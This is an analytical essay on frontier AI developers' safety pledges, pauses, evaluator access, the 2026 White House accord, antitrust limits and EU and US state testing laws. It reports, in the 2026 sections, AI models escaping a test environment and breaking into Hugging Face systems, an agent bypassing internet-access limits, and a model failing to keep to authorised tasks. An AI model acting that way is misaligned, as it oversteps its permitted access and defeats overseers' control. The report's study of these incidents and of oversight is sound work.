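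Other developers also released models before publishing the expected safety information. Besides the Gemini 2.5 Pro case, *Lab Behavior & Industry*, an online tracker of developers' conduct, lists GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025 without a technical safety report. A day later, OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would continue to publish its findings "with each frontier model release". The release is consistent with that statement if GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. This is a question of labelling, as with Google's "experimental" release.

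### OpenAI's clause about rivals

In announcing the same April 2025 revision, OpenAI wrote, "If another frontier AI developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards ..." Fortune (2025) reports that this line drew criticism.

Under its own conditions, OpenAI can use the clause only if it rigorously confirms that a rival has released or developed such a system and judges that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

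OpenAI reasons that a rival's release can raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI does, which limits what its own safeguards can achieve. If people can already get instructions for an attack from a widely available model, a refusal by ChatGPT protects fewer people. The argument is weaker when the rival's model is obscure or hard to use, because offering the same dangerous help to ChatGPT's enormous audience could add considerably to the risk. OpenAI also judges for itself whether the added risk is meaningful, at a time when it would be losing business to the less careful company.

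Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 80 out of 100, another careful company's rate 75, and a reckless company's rate 30. Under the clause, OpenAI could lower its safeguards to 31, because they would still be more protective than the reckless company's. The other careful company could do the same if it had the same clause. The two could not then use the clause to drive each other any lower, because each would have to stay above the rival it cited to justify the change. The clause therefore limits a race to the bottom, but only to just above the level of the least careful developer.

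Rivals' conduct can also influence OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, assesses whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the risk that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI has promised a public announcement if it adjusts the safeguards it requires. It is less clear that outsiders would learn of a case in which the committee kept the usual standard but found it easier to meet because a competitor had already raised the risk.

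For models at the framework's highest danger level, Critical, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. This pledge is conditional, because the clause about rivals also covers Critical models. OpenAI also removed persuasion risks from the framework, saying they did not fit its definition of severe harm, which required thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

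Google DeepMind similarly said in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of some protections might depend on whether other developers adopted comparable ones.

### Anthropic gives up its pause pledge

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates the safeguards the company plans to maintain whatever others do from a more ambitious list it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the ambitious list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic also dropped its general promise to pause when its safeguards were inadequate. In a statement to Business Insider, relayed by Firstpost, the company attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

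Anthropic gives a fuller explanation, starting with how hard it is to tell when a model has crossed a threshold. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing these tests does not show that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and developers release stronger models before such trials finish. This uncertain evidence has done little to convince governments or other companies to act.

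Anthropic also doubts that it could meet the higher standards alone. It cites a RAND report which judged that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to be sure of complying, but it says it chose not to because this would have undermined the purpose of the policy.

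Anthropic's most important argument is that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet.

Gan's model of the race only partly supports this argument, because in the model one developer's strict limit lowers the risk even though its rivals barely respond. But Gan assumes that all developers are equally careful, and a pause could do harm if the company that paused was much safer than the ones that overtook it. Anthropic has an interest in believing that it is much safer than its rivals, and they would dispute that.

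Anthropic's old and new policies also differ a little less than the company suggests. It describes the previous version as binding "without regard to" what other developers did, but a footnote added in October 2024 allowed Anthropic to consider lower safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections.

Some promises to delay remain, but they depend on where competitors stand. They apply only to "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. The table compares these promises with OpenAI's clause.

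| Developer | Situation | What it promises or permits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A rival has a dangerous system with weaker safeguards | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, but must say so and stay more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic | It has a clear lead in highly capable models | It will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has the lead |
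| Anthropic | All rivals with such models can show that risk is contained | It will match or exceed their protection, and delay if it has to |
| Anthropic | A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | It will make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| Anthropic | It is level with a careless rival | It makes no specific promise to delay |

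Models of races predict the greatest danger in the last situation, because neither company has a lead to spare. Anthropic's commitments to delay apply when it is ahead or when everyone is being careful, which is when delay sets it back least. If it proceeds partly because competitors are making the world dangerous anyway, it must explain that reasoning in a published Risk Report and get approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. These steps make the decision easier to scrutinise but do not prevent it.

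### Weaker signal or more honest promise

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments". But he appreciates the company's honesty, and argues that withdrawing a promise openly shows more integrity than breaking it quietly later. These judgements are compatible, because a promise can accurately describe a company's plans and still be weak evidence of its character.

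The earlier example helps show why. A hasty developer declined the demanding pledge because it would have lost 14 by signing and gained only 10 in trust. Suppose the pledge applies only if all four of the developer's rivals are careful too. If each rival has an independent 70% chance of being careful, there is only a 24% chance that the pledge applies. The hasty developer's expected loss falls from 14 to about 3.4, which is less than the 10 it gains in trust, so it signs. The pledge would deter hasty developers only if the chance of it applying were above 71%.

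This comparison overstates the strength of the unconditional pledge because it assumes that a developer could not escape it. Anthropic could change its policy with its board's approval, and a hasty developer might have made the same pledge on the same terms. Rivals who understood this had little reason to treat the original pause pledge as proof of Anthropic's intentions, so they lost little when Anthropic dropped it. Anthropic's own staff may have lost more, because the company says the old policy made them build safeguards sooner and describes its new public goals as "not hard commitments".

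A conditional promise is also closer to what a careful developer would do in models such as Han's and the one in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where restraint often benefits a developer only if its rivals reciprocate. Rivals would not believe a developer in that position if it promised to hold back whatever happened. Promising to hold back if they do gives them a reason to hold back too.

A conditional commitment works only if rivals can tell whether its condition has been met. Anthropic requires "strong evidence" about all relevant competitors, and admits that it will often lack the information and have to use its judgement. If Anthropic kept developing a dangerous model, a rival could not easily tell whether it had broken its promise or was unconvinced by another company's safety measures. OpenAI's clause is easier to check when its trigger is a public release, which everyone can see.

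Conditional promises can also leave each developer waiting for another to act first. If two developers each promise to slow down once there is strong evidence that the other has done so, both can keep racing without breaking their word. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by encouraging developers to "invest in legible demonstrations" of their safety work, meaning demonstrations that others can check. A company that wanted Anthropic to slow down would then have a reason to open itself to inspection. Without inspection, the promise is little more than a statement that Anthropic would prefer a slower race.

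### What revision does to the next promise

Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge after about 29 months, before the pledge had caused a long halt. How much a rival should infer from this depends on what a careful developer would have done under the same pressure. Suppose half of careful developers and 90% of hasty ones would have withdrawn such a pledge. Among 40 careful and 60 hasty developers, 20 careful and 54 hasty ones would withdraw. A rival that initially saw a 40% chance that Anthropic was careful should then lower its estimate to 27%. If Anthropic is right that no responsible developer could have kept the pledge alone, the withdrawal is not evidence about whether the company is careful, and the rival should stay at 40%.

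Even a rival that accepted Anthropic's explanation would have reason to trust its next promise of the same kind less. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards, which it could sustain, but gave up the part of its policy that might have lost it its competitive position. This is Patell and Guest's power-shift problem, in which the temptation to break a promise outgrows the penalty. Rivals have the same reason to doubt other developers, who face the same competition and have said less about what they would do.

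Frequent revision adds to the uncertainty. Anthropic kept version 1.0 of its policy for almost 13 months but replaced version 3.0 after 37 days, and had reached version 3.4 by 8 July 2026. Many of these changes may be small improvements, and a policy for a fast-moving technology would soon become useless without corrections. But Anthropic commits only to publishing each new version by the day it takes effect, so a rival that relied on the old one might get no warning. A fixed notice period of, say, six months would let rivals plan around the policy while Anthropic kept correcting it.

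If observers punish an honest revision as severely as a broken promise, a developer will do better to leave the promise in place and stretch its terms, by calling a release experimental or deciding that a model is not at the frontier. If they do not punish revisions at all, a developer risks nothing by making promises. A rival should probably give a developer credit for announcing the change, but stop relying on its promises to make large sacrifices in the distant future.

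Version 3.0 moves partly towards promises that outsiders can check sooner. Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, describing the dangers of its current models and any departures from the safeguards it reported before. It must obtain an outside review if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk. A rival will know within six months whether a report has appeared, whereas it might have had to wait years to find out whether Anthropic would pause.

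## Pauses and joint pledges in 2026

Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause in February 2026, yet by the end of that summer both Anthropic and OpenAI had stopped some of their work for safety reasons. Both companies lost time by stopping, but they did so during a series of security incidents that gave both careful and hasty developers a reason to stop.

### OpenAI pauses first

In July, employees of AI companies joined other computer scientists in signing the "Pacing the Frontier" letter about tools for a later slowdown. Fudenberg and Koh put the number of signatories at more than 1,300. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, all the leading developers supported the letter and adopted its mild term, "pacing". Because they all supported it, a rival could learn little from the letter about any one company.

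The same month, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic and Meta also disclosed tests in which their models had reached systems they were not supposed to access.

On 14 August, Anthropic said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its report. Four days later, OpenAI announced that it was pausing some of its work because it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical level of danger in cybersecurity. OpenAI later explained in *Path to Astra* that for two weeks it had paused one kind of training on models it was preparing for release, and that it had delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

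OpenAI's Preparedness Framework promised a halt at the Critical level, but the company stopped some work when it only suspected that Astra had reached that level. It was rewriting the framework at the time and could have loosened the rule instead. This is fairly good evidence that the company took its promise seriously.

OpenAI had other reasons to pause, however. Several senior safety staff had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, told Axios that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might have worried about another break-in.

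Anthropic announced on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and was pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its own models had gained access to other organisations' systems during security tests, which was reason enough to act, even though this looks like a response to OpenAI's announcement 13 days earlier.

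A pause can be weaker evidence that a developer is careful when it follows a serious incident, because many hasty developers would pause then too. Suppose 40 of 100 developers are careful and the rest are hasty, and that 90% of careful developers and 70% of hasty ones would pause after an incident. Then 36 careful and 42 hasty developers pause, so a rival that sees a pause should raise its estimate that the developer is careful only from 40% to 46%. Without an incident, perhaps 30% of careful developers and 5% of hasty ones would pause, so a pause would raise the estimate to 80% (12 in 15).

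### The September essay and OpenAI's second pause

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons why developers now had to slow down. The first was that AI had begun to help build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, which had sped up progress since roughly the summer. The second was his fear that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could be able to take over much of the internet. He urged every developer to act as though the attack had been its own failure.

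Altman promised to match the essay's one unconditional commitment, to admit outside evaluators. Musk's endorsement was less of a concession. He added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would protect customers from a dangerous model without easing the race to build one. It could even make restraint harder to sustain by giving developers longer to build a secret lead, as in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

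Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed with the call for a common slowdown. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that he implied the industry did not need one and pointed out that Meta had already delayed its Muse model. A rival might reasonably consider Meta as cautious as a company that supports the slowdown but has delayed nothing.

By 25 September, OpenAI had paused again, this time halting training and evaluation of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India attributed the decision to an agent that had bypassed limits on its internet access during a training run five days earlier. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests.

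OpenAI later acknowledged that the September pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Outsiders could see that GPT-6.1 Astra had not appeared, but not whether training had stopped. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards, so OpenAI would decide when the pause ended.

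OpenAI's main rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic launched new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan account, counts four Gemini 4 models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November. These releases show that OpenAI's pause did not lead to a general halt, but they do not prove that either company ignored it, since both had probably trained the models before it began.

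### Evaluators inside the companies

Altman made his promise about evaluators within hours or days of Amodei's, but both companies took longer to keep their promises. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group and that Anthropic would pay for the evaluation. The choice was awkward because a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody with other significant business with a developer should do this work, and Anthropic's own requirements for evaluators include independence.

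METR, whose six staff members arrived in October, was a stronger one. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers of access:

- Evaluators with the narrowest access, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval before they publish.
- A middle group receives more information and can publish without permission.
- METR, alone at the top, also has access comparable to an employee's.

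Anthropic can require the evaluator METR to remove details about customers, legal advice or the design of its models. But METR may publicly describe what kind of material it had to remove and whether it thinks the removal was justified. Rivals can then learn whether METR objects to a removal, even though they cannot see the removed material.

METR's first findings from inside Anthropic appeared on 5 November. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Rivals still learned something important about Anthropic's progress, but it would hardly encourage them to slow down.

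The same critic says METR's work at Anthropic began on 12 August, a month before Amodei's pledge. Some of what Amodei promised was therefore already under way. The pledge made it a public commitment, widened access and gave Anthropic something to lose by withdrawing it.

In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the company had fired them for communicating with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report carried in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalising contracts with assessors. If staff do fear contact with evaluators, evaluators with an office pass and a laptop will still know far less about the company than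 an employee does.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but reached the same conclusion about access. He also noted that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord, without mentioning Altman's earlier, stronger pledge.

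Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic, too, has given evaluators less than it promised. Even so, the evaluator pledge is the best example from 2026 of one developer's commitment changing what another did. OpenAI announced that it would copy a specific practice, named its assessors and signed contracts. But it copied the practice in a weaker form, so a rival relying on Altman's September post would have overestimated OpenAI's response.

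### The White House accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine summarises the four layers of control that it recommends for companies training and deploying the most advanced models:

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats.
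- **Internal checking.** A separate team confirms that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
- **External checking.** An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- **Board oversight.** An independent committee of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The signatories face no penalty if they ignore the accord. President Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves.

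Some signatories were already doing much of this. According to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has used independent evaluations before releasing models since GPT-4, and outside groups tested GPT-5's ability to deceive people and carry out cyberattacks. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored AI. The developers approved which private details METR could publish. An independent board committee that hears directly from outside auditors may have been newer for some companies, but a large company can set one up without delaying a model.

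The accord therefore fails the separating condition. If signing costs a careful developer 1 and a hasty one 2, and both gain 10 in goodwill, both sign. Pressure from a president can produce pooling even when a pledge is demanding. In the earlier example, a hasty developer refused a pledge that would have cost it 14 and brought it only 10. If refusing also cost it 5 in lost government favour, it would sign, because signing would leave it 4 worse off and refusing would leave it 5 worse off.

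The accord's third layer leaves signatories a wide choice of external auditor. A company could hire a firm that depends on it for other business and must ask its permission to publish, or an independent group that can report freely. Rivals can therefore learn more from how each company carries out the accord, as in OpenAI's and Anthropic's agreements with METR, than from its signature.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. These meetings could settle questions that have made earlier pledges hard to judge, such as whether an experimental version counts as a release, or how soon a company must disclose a serious incident. Once companies share a definition, a rival can recognise a breach without guessing at the offender's motives. The meetings could also show that a company's intentions have changed, for instance if it stopped sending senior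 staff or began to resist standards it had once proposed.

Those benefits depend on companies sharing real information. The accord doesn't require them to, and a developer that is behind has an obvious reason to take in more information than it shares.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November, Amodei disclosed in his second essay that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long initial stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. The company wanted time to protect its model weights from theft and to make its models follow their intended values more reliably. Amodei said that no actual or suspected incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

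Anthropic's CEO called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead. Unlike the pledges to delay in Anthropic's scaling policy, this delay did not depend on rivals' actions.

Anthropic used the delay to work on safety and security. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. It also began requiring tightly restricted computer clusters for its most sensitive models. Smaller research projects continued. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’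 on AI* adds that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, postponed the full internal use of one advanced model, and paused the general release of new ones.

If Amodei's account is right, this delay should count for more than OpenAI's pauses, which followed incidents or signs of danger. But his account is hard to check. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training start in January. A company could also describe an ordinary hold-up, such as a late delivery of chips, as a safety measure. Suppose this raises the share of hasty developers that announce such a delay from 5% to 25%. A rival's estimate of the chance that the developer is careful then falls from 80% to 44% (12 in 27), barely above its estimate before the announcement.

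In the prospectus for its share sale, filed on 26 October, Anthropic told investors that it had recently delayed pretraining for more than a month to improve protection against theft. Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, even the sceptical critic accepts that Anthropic postponed something. Anthropic also warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Investor-protection law thus made a voluntary delay more believable to rivals, although a company's reasons for a delay are still harder to disprove than the delay itself.

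The commercial loss is less clear. Anthropic kept selling new models through the autumn, and its shares rose by about 7% the morning the essay came out. An index provider was also adding the stock that day, which forced some funds to buy it, so how much of the rise came from the news is unknown. An earlier sacrifice may have been larger. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost much of a several-month lead.

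### A fortnight's wait

Anthropic also announced an experiment meant to slow recursive self-improvement. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait absurdly short. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from dangerously capable AI. With one wait per generation, the total delay would be at most 84 days.

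The delay would be shorter still, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose the new one would let them work 20% faster. During the wait they do 14 days' worth of work instead of 16.8, and they then make up the difference in a little over two days with the new model. If it would have doubled their speed, the delay would be seven days. The rule therefore causes little delay now but will cause more as self-improvement gets stronger, which is when Anthropic would be most tempted to drop it.

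Rivals cannot see whether Anthropic keeps to the rule. The company decides which work counts as safety research, and Tech Trenches notes that the essay does not provide for anyone to check the 14 days or publish a record of them. METR's staff could do so, since they already have access to internal tools. A short wait confirmed by METR would be more useful to a rival than a long one taken on trust.

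Anthropic's call for a 60-to-90-day law is weaker evidence of its intentions than the 14 days it has imposed on itself, because the law would also bind its competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complained in remarks carried by Freedom Bunker that such rules would let established companies shut out newcomers.

Anthropic's lobbying gave critics further grounds for doubt. In October, Politico reported on a draft bill that the company had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the draft would have overridden some state rules on disclosure and outside evaluation, whereas Amodei's November essay asked that states remain free to go further in most areas. Anthropic had meanwhile said it would revise that part of the draft. A rival trying to judge what the company wants should probably give more weight to text written for legislators than to a public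 essay.

### What followed each act

| Act | Visible cost | Could outsiders check it? | What rivals did next | Other explanations for their response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July | Almost none for companies | Yes, the signatures were public | Leading developers adopted the language of pacing | Security incidents and worried staff |
| OpenAI's first pause, August | Two weeks of some training; a later start for its largest run | Mostly not | Anthropic announced a pause in some training environments | Anthropic's own incidents |
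| Amodei's evaluator pledge, September | Staff time and exposure of internal problems | Yes, through METR's reports, apart from redactions | OpenAI promised the same, then signed narrower agreements | OpenAI was already discussing pacing; the White House accord |
| OpenAI's second pause and the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Lost training time and sales | The missing release, but not the halt in training | Anthropic and Google continued to release models | They had probably trained those models earlier |
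| White House accord, September | Little beyond existing practice | Partly, as companies name auditors | The signatories acted together | Pressure from the president |
| Anthropic's delayed pretraining, disclosed in October and November | At least six weeks | The prospectus supports the delay but not its exact dates | OpenAI called for shared limits | OpenAI had begun making that case earlier |

The timing in the last row is misleading. OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how far AI should surpass people, on the same day as Amodei's second essay. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already called for shared measures of AI progress on 22 November, so the piece may not have been a reply to Amodei, though it looks like one. Both companies may have been reacting to the same events, or to the prospect of new legislation after a change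 in the balance of power in Washington.

Besides agreeing, OpenAI published data on its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and proposed using it to help define common thresholds. OpenAI acknowledged that the data were commercially sensitive. Rivals can use them to judge how fast OpenAI is advancing, which could support an agreed pace but could also lead a competitor to conclude that it needs to hurry.

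In the cases in the table, rivals copied statements and procedures more readily than they accepted delays. After OpenAI's September pause, the clearest delay, there was no visible halt in releases elsewhere. This pattern is only suggestive because the cases are few and have many incidents in common, but it matches what Gan's model predicts when a single developer pauses.

### How antitrust law discourages clear signals

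Developers may also have avoided answering one another directly because of antitrust law. An American company can slow down on its own for almost any reason, but if two competitors agree to slow down together, a court may treat the agreement as a restriction of output, much like two carmakers agreeing to make fewer cars. Good intentions are not a reliable defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that engineers' ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

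A company can face antitrust action for inviting a rival to collude, even if the rival never replies. In 2006, the Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, after its chief executive described on a call with investors how the company would end a price war with its only competitor. The commission treated the remarks as an invitation to collude. A chief executive who announced that his company would delay its next model by three months if a named rival did the same would take a similar risk.

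Antitrust law conflicts directly with the theory of signals. In models where restraint depends on reciprocity, the most useful promise names the action, states the condition and gives rivals a way to confirm that the condition has been met. A prosecutor would look for the same details as evidence of an offer to collude. A vague statement about the need for caution is legally safer, but it is a weak signal because any developer can make it. Companies can also usually ask the government for common rules without breaking antitrust law, which may be one reason they address so many appeals for a slowdown to Washington instead of to each other.

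Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. In practice this would mean a waiver allowing developers to agree on a pace without facing an antitrust case. A waiver looked unlikely to come quickly, because the president had just rejected a slowdown. In a passage quoted by The Indian Express, Amodei noted that passing laws takes time, so he also wanted companies to begin setting standards voluntarily.

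Felstead (2025) makes the most detailed proposals, in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. He identifies four antitrust concerns: restricting output, fixing prices, dividing up markets and exchanging commercially sensitive information. He wants to protect cooperation ranging from joint safety tests and reports of near-misses to an agreement to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. He argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution can prevent such work, because a company's lawyers may advise against it. In 2024, Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on permissible safety cooperation. That was also the last year companies could rely on the government's general 2000 guidelines for collaboration between competitors.

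Felstead proposes two kinds of remedy. Congress could create safe harbours, modelled on existing laws on information sharing and joint research, to protect specified conduct from liability. One such law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, limits the damages that registered research ventures can face. Regulators could also explain in advance what they will allow. The Justice Department already does this for individual plans through business review letters, in which it states whether it intends to challenge a plan.

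These remedies fit some kinds of cooperation better than others. Joint tests and incident reports resemble the research and information sharing that existing laws protect. But a joint pause directly limits what companies produce, and it is hard to weigh the lower risk of catastrophe against the loss to customers. A narrow safe harbour could cover a pause that begins when a company's model fails an agreed test and ends when an outside evaluator confirms the problem is fixed. Each developer would then pause in response to the danger of its own model, and a competitor whose model passed would have no reason to stop.

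METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could in principle report whether each has kept to its stated safeguards without the companies having to exchange secrets. But if competitors use an intermediary to coordinate product release dates, a court can treat their separate dealings with it as a single agreement. A public report comparing each company's conduct with its own published promises would therefore be much safer than a private assurance to one company that the other is slowing down.

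## What compulsory testing and disclosure laws reveal

Developers that agree among themselves to slow down risk an antitrust case, but they can all obey the same law without that risk. By December 2026, the European Union and three American states had enacted laws on the most capable AI models. These laws leave developers a good deal of choice in how they comply, and the state laws make them publish much of what they choose. Rivals may therefore learn something about a developer's intentions from its compliance, contrary to the claim under test.

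### Four meanings of mandatory testing

Rivals learn very different amounts from the various laws that people call "mandatory testing". A law can require a developer to test a model but let the developer keep the result private. It can set a standard that the model must pass before release, as governments do for the brakes on a new car. It can also require the developer to report confidentially to a regulator or to publish the result.

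| Duty | Where it applies | Who sees the result | What a rival can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the model | EU AI Act, for the most capable models | The developer and the EU regulator | That the law requires testing, but not how the model did |
| Pass a fixed standard | None of the four laws | Usually a regulator | That every model on sale has reached the minimum |
| Report confidentially | All four laws | Regulators | Almost nothing directly |
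| Publish | The three state laws, and the EU on a few subjects | Everyone | How developers' policies and results differ |

New York came closest to a fixed standard with a bill its legislature passed in 2025, which would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law, set out in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced that text and dropped the prohibition.

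### The European duty to test

The EU AI Act covers general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots. Developers must keep technical documents for regulators, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have stricter duties. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws.

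Article 55 requires developers of these models to run up-to-date evaluations, including adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave. Developers must also reduce the risks they find, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Act does not name the tests or set a pass mark.

These duties began on 2 August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model.

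The Act has the clearest duty to test of the four laws, but rivals learn little about the results. They can read the summary of training material, and the Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. The evaluations go to regulators, who must protect trade secrets. Rivals mainly gain some assurance that a competitor selling in Europe has tested its model, because it faces a large fine if it has not.

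### What three American states require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York and Illinois later copied much of it. All three laws apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations. The heavier duties apply only to those whose revenue, including affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

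AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of the law. A large developer must do four main things:

- publish a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including how it identifies dangerous capabilities and decides whether to release a model
- publish a report when it releases a new model, with summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played
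- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally
- report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury

Rivals can read the framework and the release report. The other two documents are confidential and exempt from public-records requests. From January 2027, the state will publish anonymised, combined information about incidents. Because the law covers only a few large companies, a competitor may sometimes be able to guess which one had an incident.

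SB 53 requires large developers to disclose to what extent they used outside evaluators, but it does not require them to use any. This partly solves the earlier problem of ambiguous silence, because a developer that used none must now say so. Because the choice remains voluntary, the disclosure can reveal something about the developer's priorities.

New York's RAISE Act requires similar documents, and the framework it requires must describe the developer's practices "in detail". The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that the state opened its registration portal on 10 November. A week later, the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit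 to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

The Illinois governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* says the Illinois law takes effect at the start of 2027. However, the text in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* delays two of the law's most important duties until 2028, the safety framework and the independent audit.

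| Law | Position in December 2026 | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; the Commission can impose fines | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | In force | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
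| Illinois SB 315 | Starts 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

New York and Illinois will also publish lists of the large developers that have registered. A company appears on these lists only if it has trained, or begun to train, a model above the threshold. Rivals could learn more from a little-known competitor's first appearance on a list than from its first framework.

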